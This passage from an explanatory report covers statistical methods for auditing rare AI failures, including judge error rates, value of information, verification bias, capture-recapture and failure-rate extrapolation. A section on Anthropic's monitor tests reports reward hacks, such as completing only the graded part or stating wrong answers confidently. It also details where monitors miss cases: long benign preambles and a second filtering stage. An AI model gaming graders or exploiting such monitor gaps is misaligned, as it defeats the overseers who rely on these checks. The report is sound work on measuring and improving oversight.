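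An auditor who measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and applies them to another's can be badly wrong, even when the subject is the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. He measured each judge's quality by Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. For the Gemma 4 judge, J on mathematics questions was similar for the two models, at 0.64 and 0.67, but on biology questions it was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's.

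An error in the assumed rates is divided by J, so its effect on the estimate grows as the judge gets weaker. Fiedler reports a case in which using the same error rates for two models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. His remedy is to measure J separately for each model, which uses some of the labels that sharing the rates was meant to save.

Rare failures make the problem much worse. Suppose an update makes the answers of the system in the example slightly wordier, and the check's false-alarm rate rises from 0.50% to 0.51%, adding about 1,000 false flags a month. An auditor who still used the old rate would report about 2,500 additional failures, five times the true total, even though the system was no less reliable than before. If the rate fell to 0.49% instead, the formula would return a negative number of failures. Neither change could bias an estimate based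 on reviewers' verdicts on a fresh sample of flagged and unflagged interactions.

Other methods model the check's errors along with the failure rate to use a small labelled set more efficiently. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict the check's sensitivity and false-alarm rate to ranges that are plausible given the human labels, accepting a small bias in return for less variance. Mean squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all cases alike, and by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative when they also grouped cases by the check's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were few. In the example, however, a month's random sample contains about one failure. If the check missed it, their procedure would restrict the check's sensitivity to between about 6% and 65%, which rules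 out very little.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a limit instead of estimating the rate. The method calculates the flag rate of a system exactly at the limit, then allows for uncertainty in the check's error rates. It controls the risk of passing a system that should fail, but the researchers found a large gap between its performance with estimated error rates and with known ones. Their main illustration uses a limit of 25%. In this report's example, a system at a limit of 1,000 failures a month would have a flag rate of 0.504%, against 0.502% for the actual system. Measuring the false-alarm rate on 20,000 sound interactions leaves a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, about 25 times the difference the test would have to detect.

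## The view that information counts only if it could change a decision

A survey statistician would value halving the standard error of the estimated failure rate, but a decision theorist would consider the better estimate worthless if the developer would do the same thing without it.

Measuring a check's contribution in bits also ignores the decision. Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer, made this objection in a 1966 paper, which appears in Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Shannon's measure of information depends only on probabilities, so an investor's ruin and an unusual supper carry equal information if they are equally likely. Howard proposed valuing information by how much it could improve a person's choices.

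### Choosing after the signal instead of before

The *value of information* is the expected payoff of choosing after seeing a signal, minus the expected payoff of choosing before seeing it. Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Scaled to convenient dollar amounts, the work will cost the company anything from $0 to $96,000, and the lowest rival bid will be anything from $0 to $192,000, with all values equally likely. The company wins if it bids less than the rival. Its best bid is $120,000, which gives an expected profit of $27,000.

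Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who will reveal one of the unknowns before the company bids.

| What the company learns | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $27,000 | |
| Its own cost | $28,000 | $1,000 |
| The lowest rival bid | $54,000 | $27,000 |
| Both | $56,000 | $29,000 |

The rival's bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, but learning it is worth 27 times as much, because the company can use it to decide whether it wins. A cost accountant can't remove more uncertainty than a clairvoyant, so the company shouldn't pay an accountant more than the clairvoyant's price of $1,000.

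The value of a second piece of information depends on the first. Knowing the cost is worth $1,000 alone and $2,000 to a company that already knows the rival's bid, because the company can then avoid every money-losing contract. Amin and colleagues show that a signal's value when added to another signal, divided by its value alone, can be any number from zero upwards. In their rare-disease example, the probability of disease rises above 50% only after two independent positive results. If doctors treat only above that level, neither test alone would change anybody's treatment, so each is worth nothing without the other.

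### When more evidence can't hurt

Howard's calculation needs a particular decision and its stakes. In 1953 David Blackwell asked when one signal is better than another for every decision. According to *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026), this is true exactly when the worse signal is a *garbling* of the better one, meaning that someone with the better signal could reproduce the worse one by adding random noise. Suppose an engineer made the example's check discard half its flags at random. Its sensitivity would fall from 40% to 20% and its false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.25%. Anyone with the original flags could do the same by tossing a coin to decide whether to keep each one, so the original check is at least as good for every decision.

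Most pairs of checks have no such ranking. In the earlier textbook model, a strict version of the check had a sensitivity of 3.7% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 50,000. Neither the strict version nor the original is a garbling of the other. A developer who wants to lock an account automatically after a flag would probably choose the strict version, and one who wants to find more failures would choose the original. But both are garblings of the underlying score, so auditors lose no information by storing the score and setting the threshold later.

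Even ranking two checks on their own may not settle which one to add. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) shows that two signals that can't be ranked on their own can sometimes be ranked once a third, independent source is added to each. An audit's random sample is already such a source.

Seeing two signals is always at least as informative as seeing one of them, a property that *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) requires of any sensible ordering. The statistician I. J. Good gave the corresponding result for decisions in 1967. For a person who maximises expected utility and gets the evidence free,

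average over the possible results of (best expected utility after seeing the result) ≥ best expected utility without it

As in the earlier discussion of correlation neglect, an ideal user can do no worse than ignore the result, and ignoring it makes the two sides equal.

An auditor may have good reason to decline a check, even though Good's theorem seems to imply accepting every one on offer. Reading the flags takes time, and reviewers may misjudge what a flag means. Amin and colleagues prove, for several common measures of loss, that the benefit people actually get from a signal equals its value under ideal use minus a penalty for misusing it, and the penalty can exceed that value.

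### Net benefit

Medical researchers have a practical version of this calculation that doesn't require a full list of costs. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced it for prediction models and diagnostic tests. It starts from a *threshold probability*, the risk at which a person would just agree to be treated. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. At that threshold the odds are 1 to 4, so he must consider a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If t is the threshold and N the number of cases,

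net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × t/(1 − t)

Vickers and colleagues applied this to 740 men whose blood tests had led doctors to recommend a biopsy, about a quarter of whom had cancer. Using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy was better than biopsying everyone at thresholds of about 10% or more, and better than biopsying nobody at thresholds up to about 90%. The researchers guessed that most men's thresholds lie between 10% and 40%, so the model was worth using for nearly all the men, even though they would disagree about how bad an unnecessary biopsy is.

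In an audit, reading an interaction takes the place of the biopsy. The next table applies the formula to the constructed example, assuming that reviewers recognise every failure they read. It multiplies net benefit by the 10 million interactions, so reading nothing scores zero and one unit equals one failure found with no reading effort.

| Read an interaction if its chance of failure is at least | Net benefit of reading all flags | Net benefit of reading everything | Best choice |
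|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −305 | about −100,500 | Read nothing |
| 1 in 1,000 | 150 | about −9,500 | Read the flags |
| 1 in 50,000 | 199 | 300 | Read everything |

The check is useful at any threshold between about 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 251. At three minutes a reading, reading all its flags is the best of the three choices for a developer whose limit for finding one failure is between 12.5 and about 1,660 hours of reviewers' time. Axelsson's security officer wanted half of all alarms to be real, which is a threshold of 1 in 2. Much of the disagreement over false alarms is about this threshold, so people could state theirs before arguing about the check.

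Auditors need to calculate net benefit on interactions that nobody used to build the check. Vickers and colleagues describe a model whose 20 variables are random numbers, fitted to 500 patients, 50 of whom had the disease. Such a model will typically rank a sick patient above a healthy one about 70% of the time when tested on the same patients, but only half the time on new ones.

Net benefit also counts every find as equally valuable. That is reasonable for leaked passwords, because somebody has to change each one, but a developer who can locate a software fault from three examples gains little from a fourth. The formula also omits the value of what random reading reveals about the failure rate, which matters most when the developer has to decide something about the whole system.

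### Two decisions about the same system

Suppose a developer must decide whether to keep or withdraw a feature, and considers two possible failure rates equally likely. The developer should keep the feature if the lower rate is correct and withdraw it otherwise, and either mistake costs $1 million. Without evidence about which rate is correct, either choice has an expected loss of $500,000.

In the first case the possible rates are 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000. The present audit, with its 20,000 random readings a month, would produce an average of 0.8 confirmed finds at the low rate and 8 at the high rate. The developer's best rule is to withdraw the feature after four or more finds. This rule is wrong 0.9% of the time if the rate is low and 4.2% of the time if it is high. The average is 2.6%, which leaves an expected loss of about $26,000. By Howard's argument, no added check could be worth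 more than that for this decision, even a perfect one. The developer could also wait for a second month of ordinary reading, which would reduce the chance of a wrong decision to about 0.3%.

In the second case the rates are 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200,000, and the audit would produce 0.8 or 0.08 finds on average. The best rule is to withdraw after any find. This rule is wrong 45% of the time at the higher rate, because the audit often finds nothing, and 8% of the time at the lower rate. The average error rate is 26%, and a perfect check would be worth about $263,000, ten times as much as in the first case.

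The proposed check could supply nearly all of that. If reviewers used their 20,000 readings on flagged interactions, they would expect 64 finds at the higher rate and 6.4 at the lower. If chance variation were the only source of error, a developer who set the cutoff at 25 finds would be wrong less than once in 10 million tries.

But 6.4 finds would indicate a low failure rate only if the developer knew the check's sensitivity was 40%, since a sensitivity of 4% would give the same count at the higher rate. If the developer thinks 40% and 4% are equally likely, whatever the failure rate, the chance of a wrong decision depends heavily on how reviewers divide their reading.

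| Monthly reading | Wrong decisions if sensitivity is known to be 40% | Wrong decisions if sensitivity may be 40% or 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 random interactions | 26% | 26% |
| 2,000 flags and 18,000 random interactions | 3% | 17% |
| 20,000 flags | almost none | 25% |

With a known sensitivity, even 2,000 flags are enough to make the decision fairly safe, and random reading alone would take about nine months to do as well. With an unknown one, reading nothing but flags is hardly better than having no check. The mixed plan still helps because the random sample can distinguish a low failure rate from a low sensitivity, though not very reliably. (Whether auditors can measure sensitivity at all when failures are rare is a separate problem.)

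These values also depend on what the developer believed beforehand, so an audit result that changes one developer's decision can reasonably leave another's unchanged. In the second case, a developer who was initially 95% sure of the lower rate would raise the probability of the higher rate only to 20% after a single confirmed find in the random sample, and with equal costs should keep the feature.

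### Results that lead to no action

The worked decisions assume that the developer acts on what the audit finds. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one firm's evaluation programme, starts from the premise that an evaluation has value only if it leads to a repair that would not otherwise have been made. Over five months the programme produced findings every fortnight, but the firm changed the production system only three times. This suggests that the firm lacked the capacity to make repairs rather than information about what to repair, although bundling many repairs into each release would produce the same pattern. If a firm can't repair the failures it already knows about, a check that finds 64 more mostly adds to the backlog of repairs.

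Several recent guides therefore recommend deciding in advance how a result will be used. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks evaluators to name the decisions that a result informs and the outcomes that would trigger an action, such as holding back a release or monitoring more closely. *From More to Better* (2026) recommends giving every evaluation a clear role in decisions, because each added evaluation makes the whole set harder to interpret. That role can be modest, as when an evaluation of one debugging task helps developers repair a coding agent but never blocks its launch. A rare but damaging failure, however, might block a launch even if average quality has improved.

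A list of decisions drawn up in advance can't include those that nobody has foreseen. The auditors in the earlier example who discovered invented medication doses had assigned that failure no probability and planned no response to it. A value-of-information calculation made the month before would have included no value for finding it through the random sample. The method is more useful for comparing checks for known failures than for deciding how much open-ended reading to keep.

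### A judge that the release gate ignored

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a check whose results did not affect the decision they seemed meant to inform. Their company, Lumivate, runs an agent that takes food and drink orders, and they tested it in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. A language model judged each test conversation, or round, of five to nine user turns. It gave a pass or fail on three qualities (understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice, and personalisation) and could note a suspected bug. A separate automated gate determined whether the round passed.

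In one batch of 100 rounds, the gate failed none, but people who read the same rounds confirmed 23 distinct defects. Even though the gate caught none of the 23, its sensitivity to such defects could still be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% level. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction also does not work for a gate that never flags anything, because there is no flag rate to correct.

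In a later set of 220 rounds, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate again failed none. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the program. The gate failed a round only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and it never read the judge's scores or notes. The gate behaved the same way in an earlier set of 381 rounds. It failed 121, all because the agent had returned nothing, and passed all 144 in which the agent had answered and the judge had left a note.

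The judge's information therefore had no value for the decision to pass or fail a round, and a more accurate judge wouldn't have changed that. The information was still useful because the system recorded each conversation the judge failed on one of its three qualities, and cases that recurred became permanent tests.

The judge's categories caused a second problem. Of its 125 notes, 114 were about the contents of the customer's cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. None of the judge's three categories fitted these notes, and it scored 113 of them as brand voice faults. In one scenario, a customer remembers a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would first check the cart against the allergy. The judge filed this case under brand voice too, where someone looking for safety problems would be unlikely to find it.

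The study's numbers don't support a general detection rate for judges of this kind. They come from one company's agent, and a program generated the conversations, favouring the kind of complicated orders that the gate handles worst. The denominators also differ. The title's "one in five" counts recurring patterns of failure pooled across batches, while other results count single defects or whole rounds. Zhang and colleagues credit the gate with catching two of nine patterns in the first batch, but that batch falls within the 100 rounds in which the gate gave no failing verdict. Those two catches may have come from the judge's record of cases instead. The count of 23 defects depends on one analyst's reading.

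The finding that the gate ignored the judge follows from the program and its logs, so these limits don't affect it, but they do affect what the company should do next. Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and letting them fail a round, but haven't tested this. They say the judge often detected the defect, though they sorted its notes by keyword and didn't measure how many were correct.

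Another part of the study suggests that many of the judge's notes were wrong. Two people independently read a sample of 80 rounds without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 rounds and the other in 9, and at least one of them found a defect in 16, or 20%. The judge had left notes on 57% of its 220 rounds. If the sample was similar to those 220 rounds, only about a third of the noted rounds contained a defect that either reader would have seen, though each reader missed some that the other caught. A gate that failed every noted round would then stop nearly two sound orders for each faulty one. By the net-benefit rule, that would be an improvement only if letting a faulty order through does about twice as much harm as stopping a sound one.

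## Can the check's misses be measured when failures are rare?

The constructed example assumes that the check's sensitivity is 40%. Real auditors would have to measure it, and the five views first differ on how much they need that measurement. Someone who wants more confirmed finds can start reading flags without knowing what the check misses. A survey statistician needs only a rough guess at the sensitivity, to decide how many flagged and unflagged interactions to read. But a reliability engineer needs the sensitivity to work out how many failures get past both the check and the reviewers, and a decision theorist needs it to tell whether a low number of finds means a reliable system or a poor check. In the earlier decision about withdrawing a feature, reading only flags was of little use unless the developer knew the sensitivity.

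Auditors can wait until the random sample contains enough known failures, which takes years. Every quicker method relies on an assumption that auditors can hardly test with the audit's own data.

### Waiting for known failures

The direct method is to collect failures that the auditors found without the check's help, run the check on them and count the share it flags. For a 95% margin of error of d, the usual formula for the number of known failures is

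n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

where s is the sensitivity. With s at 40% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is about 92. The example's random sample yields 0.8 confirmed finds a month, so collecting 92 would take 115 months, or nearly ten years. At one major model release every 110 days, the developer would have replaced the model about 30 times by then.

The formula also slightly underestimates the sample needed. Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick (2018), in *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, point out that it assumes the observed share will exactly match the true one. If the check flagged 46% of the known failures, the interval would be wider than planned. They instead look for the smallest sample with an 80% chance of giving an interval that is narrow enough and contains the true value, which here would be a little over 100 failures.

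A handful of known failures is too few to estimate a check's sensitivity precisely. Zhang and colleagues had nine known patterns of failure in one batch, and the 95% confidence interval for their release gate's sensitivity ran from 6% to 55%.

### Reading mostly flagged interactions

Once an audit has added the check, reviewers will know of many more than 0.8 failures a month from reading flags, but those failures can't be used to measure what the check misses. If reviewers read only flags, the measured sensitivity will be 100% whatever the true sensitivity is. If they read all 50,200 flags and 20,000 unflagged interactions, they would confirm 160 failures among the flags and, on average, 0.5 among the unflagged interactions, so the check would appear to catch 99.7% of failures.

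Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, and they often overlook it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy anyway, and 5 have cancer. Among the people with a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But three-quarters of the abnormal group had a biopsy, and only a tenth of the normal group did. A correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 scales each group up to its full size:

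(100 × 50/75) / (100 × 50/75 + 400 × 5/40) = 67/117 = 57%

The correction assumes that the people who had a biopsy are typical of others with the same scan result. In an audit, random selection within each group ensures this. If reviewers open unflagged interactions because users complained about them, they will find failures more often than in other unflagged interactions, and the correction will make the check look worse than it is. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of the correction for three screening tests at once, and an audit with several checks can use the same approach.

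Cronin and Vickers's main point is that the correction becomes unreliable when the sample contains few misses. If the 40 people with normal scans had included two with cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with one and 100% with none. They cite a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case would have lowered to 70%.

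The example's audit is in a worse position because no month can produce an estimate close to the true sensitivity of 40%. In 62% of months, reviewers who read 20,000 unflagged interactions confirm no failures, and the corrected sensitivity estimate is then 100%. By the rule of three, there could still be up to about 1,870 missed failures in the month's traffic, so the sensitivity could be as low as 10%. A single confirmed miss represents about 620 missed failures and lowers the estimate to 24%, and two lower it to 14%.

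Pooling data from several months would help if the system and the check stayed the same. To estimate the share of failures the check misses to within 10 percentage points, the auditors would need about 25 confirmed misses along with the 160 failures found among the flagged interactions. They would have to read about a million unflagged interactions to find that many misses, which would take more than four years. The estimate would also cover only failures that reviewers can recognise. In the earlier variant, where reviewers and the check both do better on blatant failures than on subtle ones, the check flags 46% of the failures that reviewers recognise but 40% of all failures.

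When the targeted behaviour is common, reading a few unflagged cases is enough to expose a poor check. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) ran two automated detectors for hostility and coercion on 1.5 million messages that people had sent to chatbots. At least one detector flagged 5% of the messages. Of 29 messages that neither flagged, four (14%, 95% interval 5.5% to 30.6%) contained mistreatment. If those 29 were typical of unflagged messages, the two detectors together caught less than half of the mistreatment, even at the lower end of the interval and with every flag correct.

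### Planting failures

When failures are rare, auditors can create them. They can write conversations in which the assistant gives away a password, or instruct a model to misbehave, then mix the transcripts into ordinary traffic and count how many of the planted ones the check flags. A team could produce 100 cases in days instead of waiting years for them to occur. Auditors can test reviewers the same way, as long as the reviewers don't know which transcripts are planted.

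The method is accurate only if the check catches planted failures as often as natural ones. In the variant with blatant and subtle failures, the check flags 70% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. If 90% of the planted cases are blatant but natural failures are evenly split, the measured sensitivity will be 64% instead of 40%. Planting more cases of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Rydevik and colleagues similarly warn that a diagnostic's results on deliberately infected animals may not match its results on animals infected in the field.

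This error probably arises partly because a failure contained in a single reply is easier to write than one that develops over a conversation. In Zhang and colleagues' food-ordering agent, the judge sometimes caught errors visible in one reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It caught almost none that depended on the whole session, as when a customer said "confirm my order" and the agent had lost track of which order that was. These results are the researchers' ratings of each type of defect, not measured rates. A test set made of single replies would not have revealed the judge's main weakness.

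Planted failures are therefore more useful for showing that a check is bad than for showing that it is good. If a check misses half of a set of blatant planted leaks, auditors have little reason to expect it to do better on natural ones, but a check that catches every planted leak may still miss most natural leaks.

### How Anthropic tested its offline monitors

*Anthropic's Alignment Risk Update (2026)*, published in April, reports tests of two monitors that search the company's internal traffic for dangerous actions by its models, mainly Claude Mythos Preview. One monitor reads only what the model wrote, including its reasoning, and the other also reads the prompt. The table shows the share of each kind of test case that each monitor flagged. The second monitor had two versions, and the table uses results from the later one.

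| Test cases | Output-only monitor | Prompt-and-output monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Models deliberately trained to misbehave | 3 of 3 | not reported |
| Benchmark in which a model pursues a hidden side task | 96% | 97% |
| Synthetic reasoning or transcripts | 72% | 100% |
| Transcripts that people wrote for an internal exercise | not reported | 5 of 5 |
| Real transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk | not reported | 5 of 7 |
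| All monitored internal traffic | 1.2% | 1% |

The rates depend heavily on who made the cases and how. The output-only monitor's 72% was measured on single pieces of reasoning by a model told to act as if it were misaligned. In some of the cases it missed, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it, which Anthropic would still like to catch. On another benchmark, the second monitor's rate fell from 87% to 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless work came before the failure, so short planted cases may overstate how well the monitor does in long agent sessions.

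The real transcripts are the closest to what an auditor wants, and the monitor did worse on them than on the synthetic ones. But there are only seven real cases, so the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 96%. People had also already noticed these cases, often by means other than the monitor, and failures that nobody noticed may be subtler.

An audit depends on what reaches a person as well as on what a monitor flags. At Anthropic, a second stage discards 95% of the prompt-and-output monitor's flags and sends a researcher about 30 summaries a week. To test this stage, the company inserted the five transcripts from the internal exercise into a day's traffic, and four came through. It didn't run the same test for the other monitor, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on the share of failures they let through. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview inadvertently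 deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the second stage passed on neither, probably because it was filtering for more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

Anthropic also tested a key component of a separate system that monitors training. The component caught about 90% of a set of reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. Several of the misses involved completing only the part of a task that would be graded, and another was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader accepted it. If such cases were more common in training than in the test set, the system would catch less than 90% of the reward hacks in training.

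To look for misses directly, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and from automated behaviour tests, choosing a substantial minority at random or by other methods that didn't rely on a model's scores. They found few important misses, which is reassuring only about common failures. Reading 1,500 random transcripts would take 50 hours at two minutes each, and even if the researchers had done this and found no misses, the monitors could still have been missing a failure in one transcript in 500.

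Sensitivity measured on failures that are indifferent to the check need not hold for a system that adapts to it.

### Comparing what two checks catch

A second check can supply failures that the auditors found without the first one's help. Suppose it catches 30% of the example's 500 failures, independently of the first check, and that reviewers read every flag from both and recognise every failure. They confirm 200 failures from the first check and 150 from the second, 60 of which carry both flags. The first check therefore caught 60 of the second's 150, which gives the correct sensitivity of 40%. The same numbers give an estimate of all failures, including those that neither check flagged:

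200 × 150 / 60 = 500

This is *capture-recapture*, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them and counting the marked ones in the next catch. It is much faster than the earlier methods. With 150 known failures, one month is enough to estimate the check's sensitivity to within about 8 percentage points.

The speed comes entirely from assuming independence. If both checks tend to catch the same failures, they might share 100 catches instead of 60. The estimated sensitivity would then be 67% and the estimated total 300. Reviewers would have confirmed 250 different failures and would believe that only 50 remained, when 250 did. If the checks tended to catch different failures and shared only 30, the estimated sensitivity would be 20% and the estimated total 1,000. Auditors can't use the counts alone to tell which case they are in, because they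 don't know the true total. With two language-model checks, the estimated total is more likely to be too low, because language models tend to share errors.

Auditors also have to confirm the flags before using the formula. Zeng and colleagues' keyword detector flagged 31,755 messages, a content filter flagged 16,484 for harassment or hate, and 3,240 messages were in both sets. If every flag is treated as correct, the formula estimates about 162,000 cases of mistreatment. Adjusting the counts for the precision Zeng and colleagues measured reduces the estimate to about 24,000. Even that estimate isn't reliable, because the two detectors look for different things. The keyword detector searches for insults and attempts to override the model's rules, while the content filter searches for toxic content, which users often request without aiming it at the model.

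### Estimating error rates without known failures

*Latent class models* dispense with known failures altogether. They treat the truth about each case as an unobserved variable and look for error rates that would explain the pattern of flags. Hui and Walter published the standard design in 1980. It applies two tests to everyone in two populations. In each population, a case can be positive on both tests, only the first, only the second or neither, and these four counts provide three independent numbers. Two populations provide six, enough to solve for six unknowns: the sensitivity and false-alarm rate of each test, and the failure rate in each population. With p as the failure rate, for example, the share of cases that both tests flag is

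s₁s₂p + f₁f₂(1 − p)

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three assumptions: the failure rate must differ between the populations, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the tests' errors must be independent of each other once we account for whether a case is really a failure. An auditor might treat coding sessions and customer conversations as the two populations, since they probably have different failure rates. But a check for leaked passwords would probably raise more false alarms on code, which would violate the assumption that each test has the same error rates in both populations.

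The independence assumption often fails in medicine. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that two tests may measure the same substance in the blood, or may both work better in severe cases. When failures are rare, even a slight dependence between false alarms can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the second check in the example also has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Both checks would then flag the same 60 real failures and, if their false alarms were independent, the same 250 sound interactions. If the false alarms had a correlation of 0.01, the 250 would rise to about 750, and an auditor using a model that assumed independence would have to attribute the extra 500 to something else, such as a much higher failure rate.

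Medical simulations are somewhat more encouraging, but they involve much more common conditions. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the results, but was still much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated conditions that affected about 23% to 54% of patients. Models that allowed for dependence did substantially better when the researchers specified which tests were dependent. When the dependence had to be inferred from the data, the models did reasonably well if only sick patients' results were dependent, but often failed to converge in more complex cases. The usual statistical signs of a poor fit don't reliably show which tests are dependent.

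Some researchers apply latent class models to repeated verdicts by a single language model. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications (2025)* allows for correlation between the repetitions, and the language model need only accept correct answers somewhat more often than wrong ones. The smallest model it tested met that condition even though it accepted 79% of wrong answers. But if a check misses the same 300 failures every time, repeating it will not reveal them. Different models can also make the same mistakes. On about half of the items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, they reported a contradiction where there was none. A latent class model would probably treat such agreement as correct.

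Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove how little the flags reveal if the checks' errors may depend on each other in any way. The failure rate could then be anything from 0% to 100%, however many language models the auditor consults. The proof is short: if the checks flagged failures and sound interactions in exactly the same pattern, the flags would look the same at every failure rate. Assuming that failures attract at least as many flags as sound interactions doesn't help, because it doesn't rule this case out. Auditors need outside evidence about the error rates. If they know that sensitivity is at least s and the false-alarm rate at most f, and the check flags a share q of the traffic, the failure rate must lie between

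(q − f)/(1 − f) and q/s

With the example's figures as the limits, that means between about 200 and 125,000 failures a month.

Rydevik and colleagues propose getting the outside evidence from a small study of known cases, then adding a much larger study in which each subject's true status is unknown. They simulated a cattle tuberculosis test on 30 or 300 animals known to be infected, followed by 10,000 to 100,000 of unknown status. They concluded that useful precision required very large samples, even though the infection rate among unvaccinated animals in the low-prevalence population was 5%, which is 1,000 times the example's failure rate. The example's audit would need more than three years to collect just 30 known failures.

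### Making failures common and extrapolating back

A developer with access to a model's internals can alter the model so that it fails more often, measure the failure rate there and estimate what it would be in the original. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, describe such a method, published in October. It needs two versions of a model, one from before and one from after the safety training that made the failure rare. At each step in writing an answer, both versions assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). ALE takes the difference between their log-probabilities, which records what the training changed, and pushes the model the other way:

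log-probability = before + α × (before − after) + a constant

Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the model before training. Raising α above 0 moves the model further in the unsafe direction, until failures become common.

ALE next chooses a value of α at which failures are frequent but the failure rate hasn't begun to level off. It finds this value by measuring how far the altered model's answers have moved from the original's, which requires no labels. It then draws and labels about 1,000 answers at that value. The labels give the failure rate at that α, and the token probabilities of the failed answers show how fast the rate is changing with α. ALE assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps changing at that pace and extends a straight line back to the original model to estimate its failure rate.

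The researchers' main example is Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, trained to compare secret codes in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. At α = 4.5, it failed on 124 of 1,024 attempts. Measuring the low rates directly, before and after training, took a few hundred thousand attempts. Across 41 such tests, 37 of ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Some of the measured rates were only a few in 100,000.

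Two of the four estimates outside that range were for longer programs, which can fail in several ways. One was about an eighth of the measured rate, and the other was five times the measured rate. A related method, importance sampling, uses the same answers but weights each failure by how likely the original model would be to produce it. This avoids the straight-line assumption but depends on the altered model producing the same failures as the original. In one test, none of the original model's failures appeared among the altered model's, and the estimate was about 1% of the true rate. An auditor would have no warning of this, because detecting it requires natural failures for comparison.

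Reichherzer and colleagues compare ALE with two other recent methods. Pernice and Aranguri label answers at several values of α and fit a line through them. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity instead of its output probabilities, then use importance sampling. A version of Angell and colleagues' method that alters the model the way ALE does was the most accurate on short pieces of code, where failures take a single form, but it needed about four times as many labels.

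All of these methods estimate how often a model fails, not how often a check misses the failures. An auditor could estimate the check's sensitivity by dividing the number of real failures it flagged by the estimated total, which in the example gives 200/500, or 40%. But if the total could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the sensitivity could be anything from 13% to 100%. ALE's results also come from one model, fixed prompts and short programs that software could mark as right or wrong, whereas the example's auditors face 10 million varied interactions.

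The auditor could instead run the check on the altered model's failures, which would supply as many test cases as the auditor wanted. This is a form of planting, with the advantage that the failures come from nearly the same model. Reichherzer and colleagues' results give some idea of how natural these cases would be. In seven of their 12 tests on longer programs, at least 90% of the original model's failures took a form that the altered model also produced, but in three the share was 12% or less.

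## Does an added check make human reviewers better or worse?

All the calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise 80% of the failures they read and never mistake a sound interaction for a failure, whether or not a check is running. But real reviewers may start to skim when they open 250 flagged conversations for each real failure, or when they know that the check has passed the conversation they are reading.

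The five views depend on this assumption to very different degrees. Someone who counts confirmed finds can tolerate a large drop in the reviewers' performance, but survey statisticians can't, because their methods treat the reviewers' verdicts as the truth. Decision theorists can promise that free information does no harm as long as people use it well, but the sceptics doubt that they will.

Some of the best evidence comes from breast-cancer screening, where cancers are rare (roughly 7 per 1,000 women in a recent Swedish trial) and researchers have tested added checks on hundreds of thousands of mammograms.

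### Three roles for a new test

*Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes three roles a new medical test can have. A *replacement* is used instead of the existing test, as MRI replaced older X-ray methods for spinal cord injuries. A *triage* test comes before the existing test and determines who goes on to it. For example, doctors use a short list of rules to decide which injured ankles need an X-ray. An *add-on* comes after the existing test, as when doctors order a further scan for cancer patients whose usual scans found no spread.

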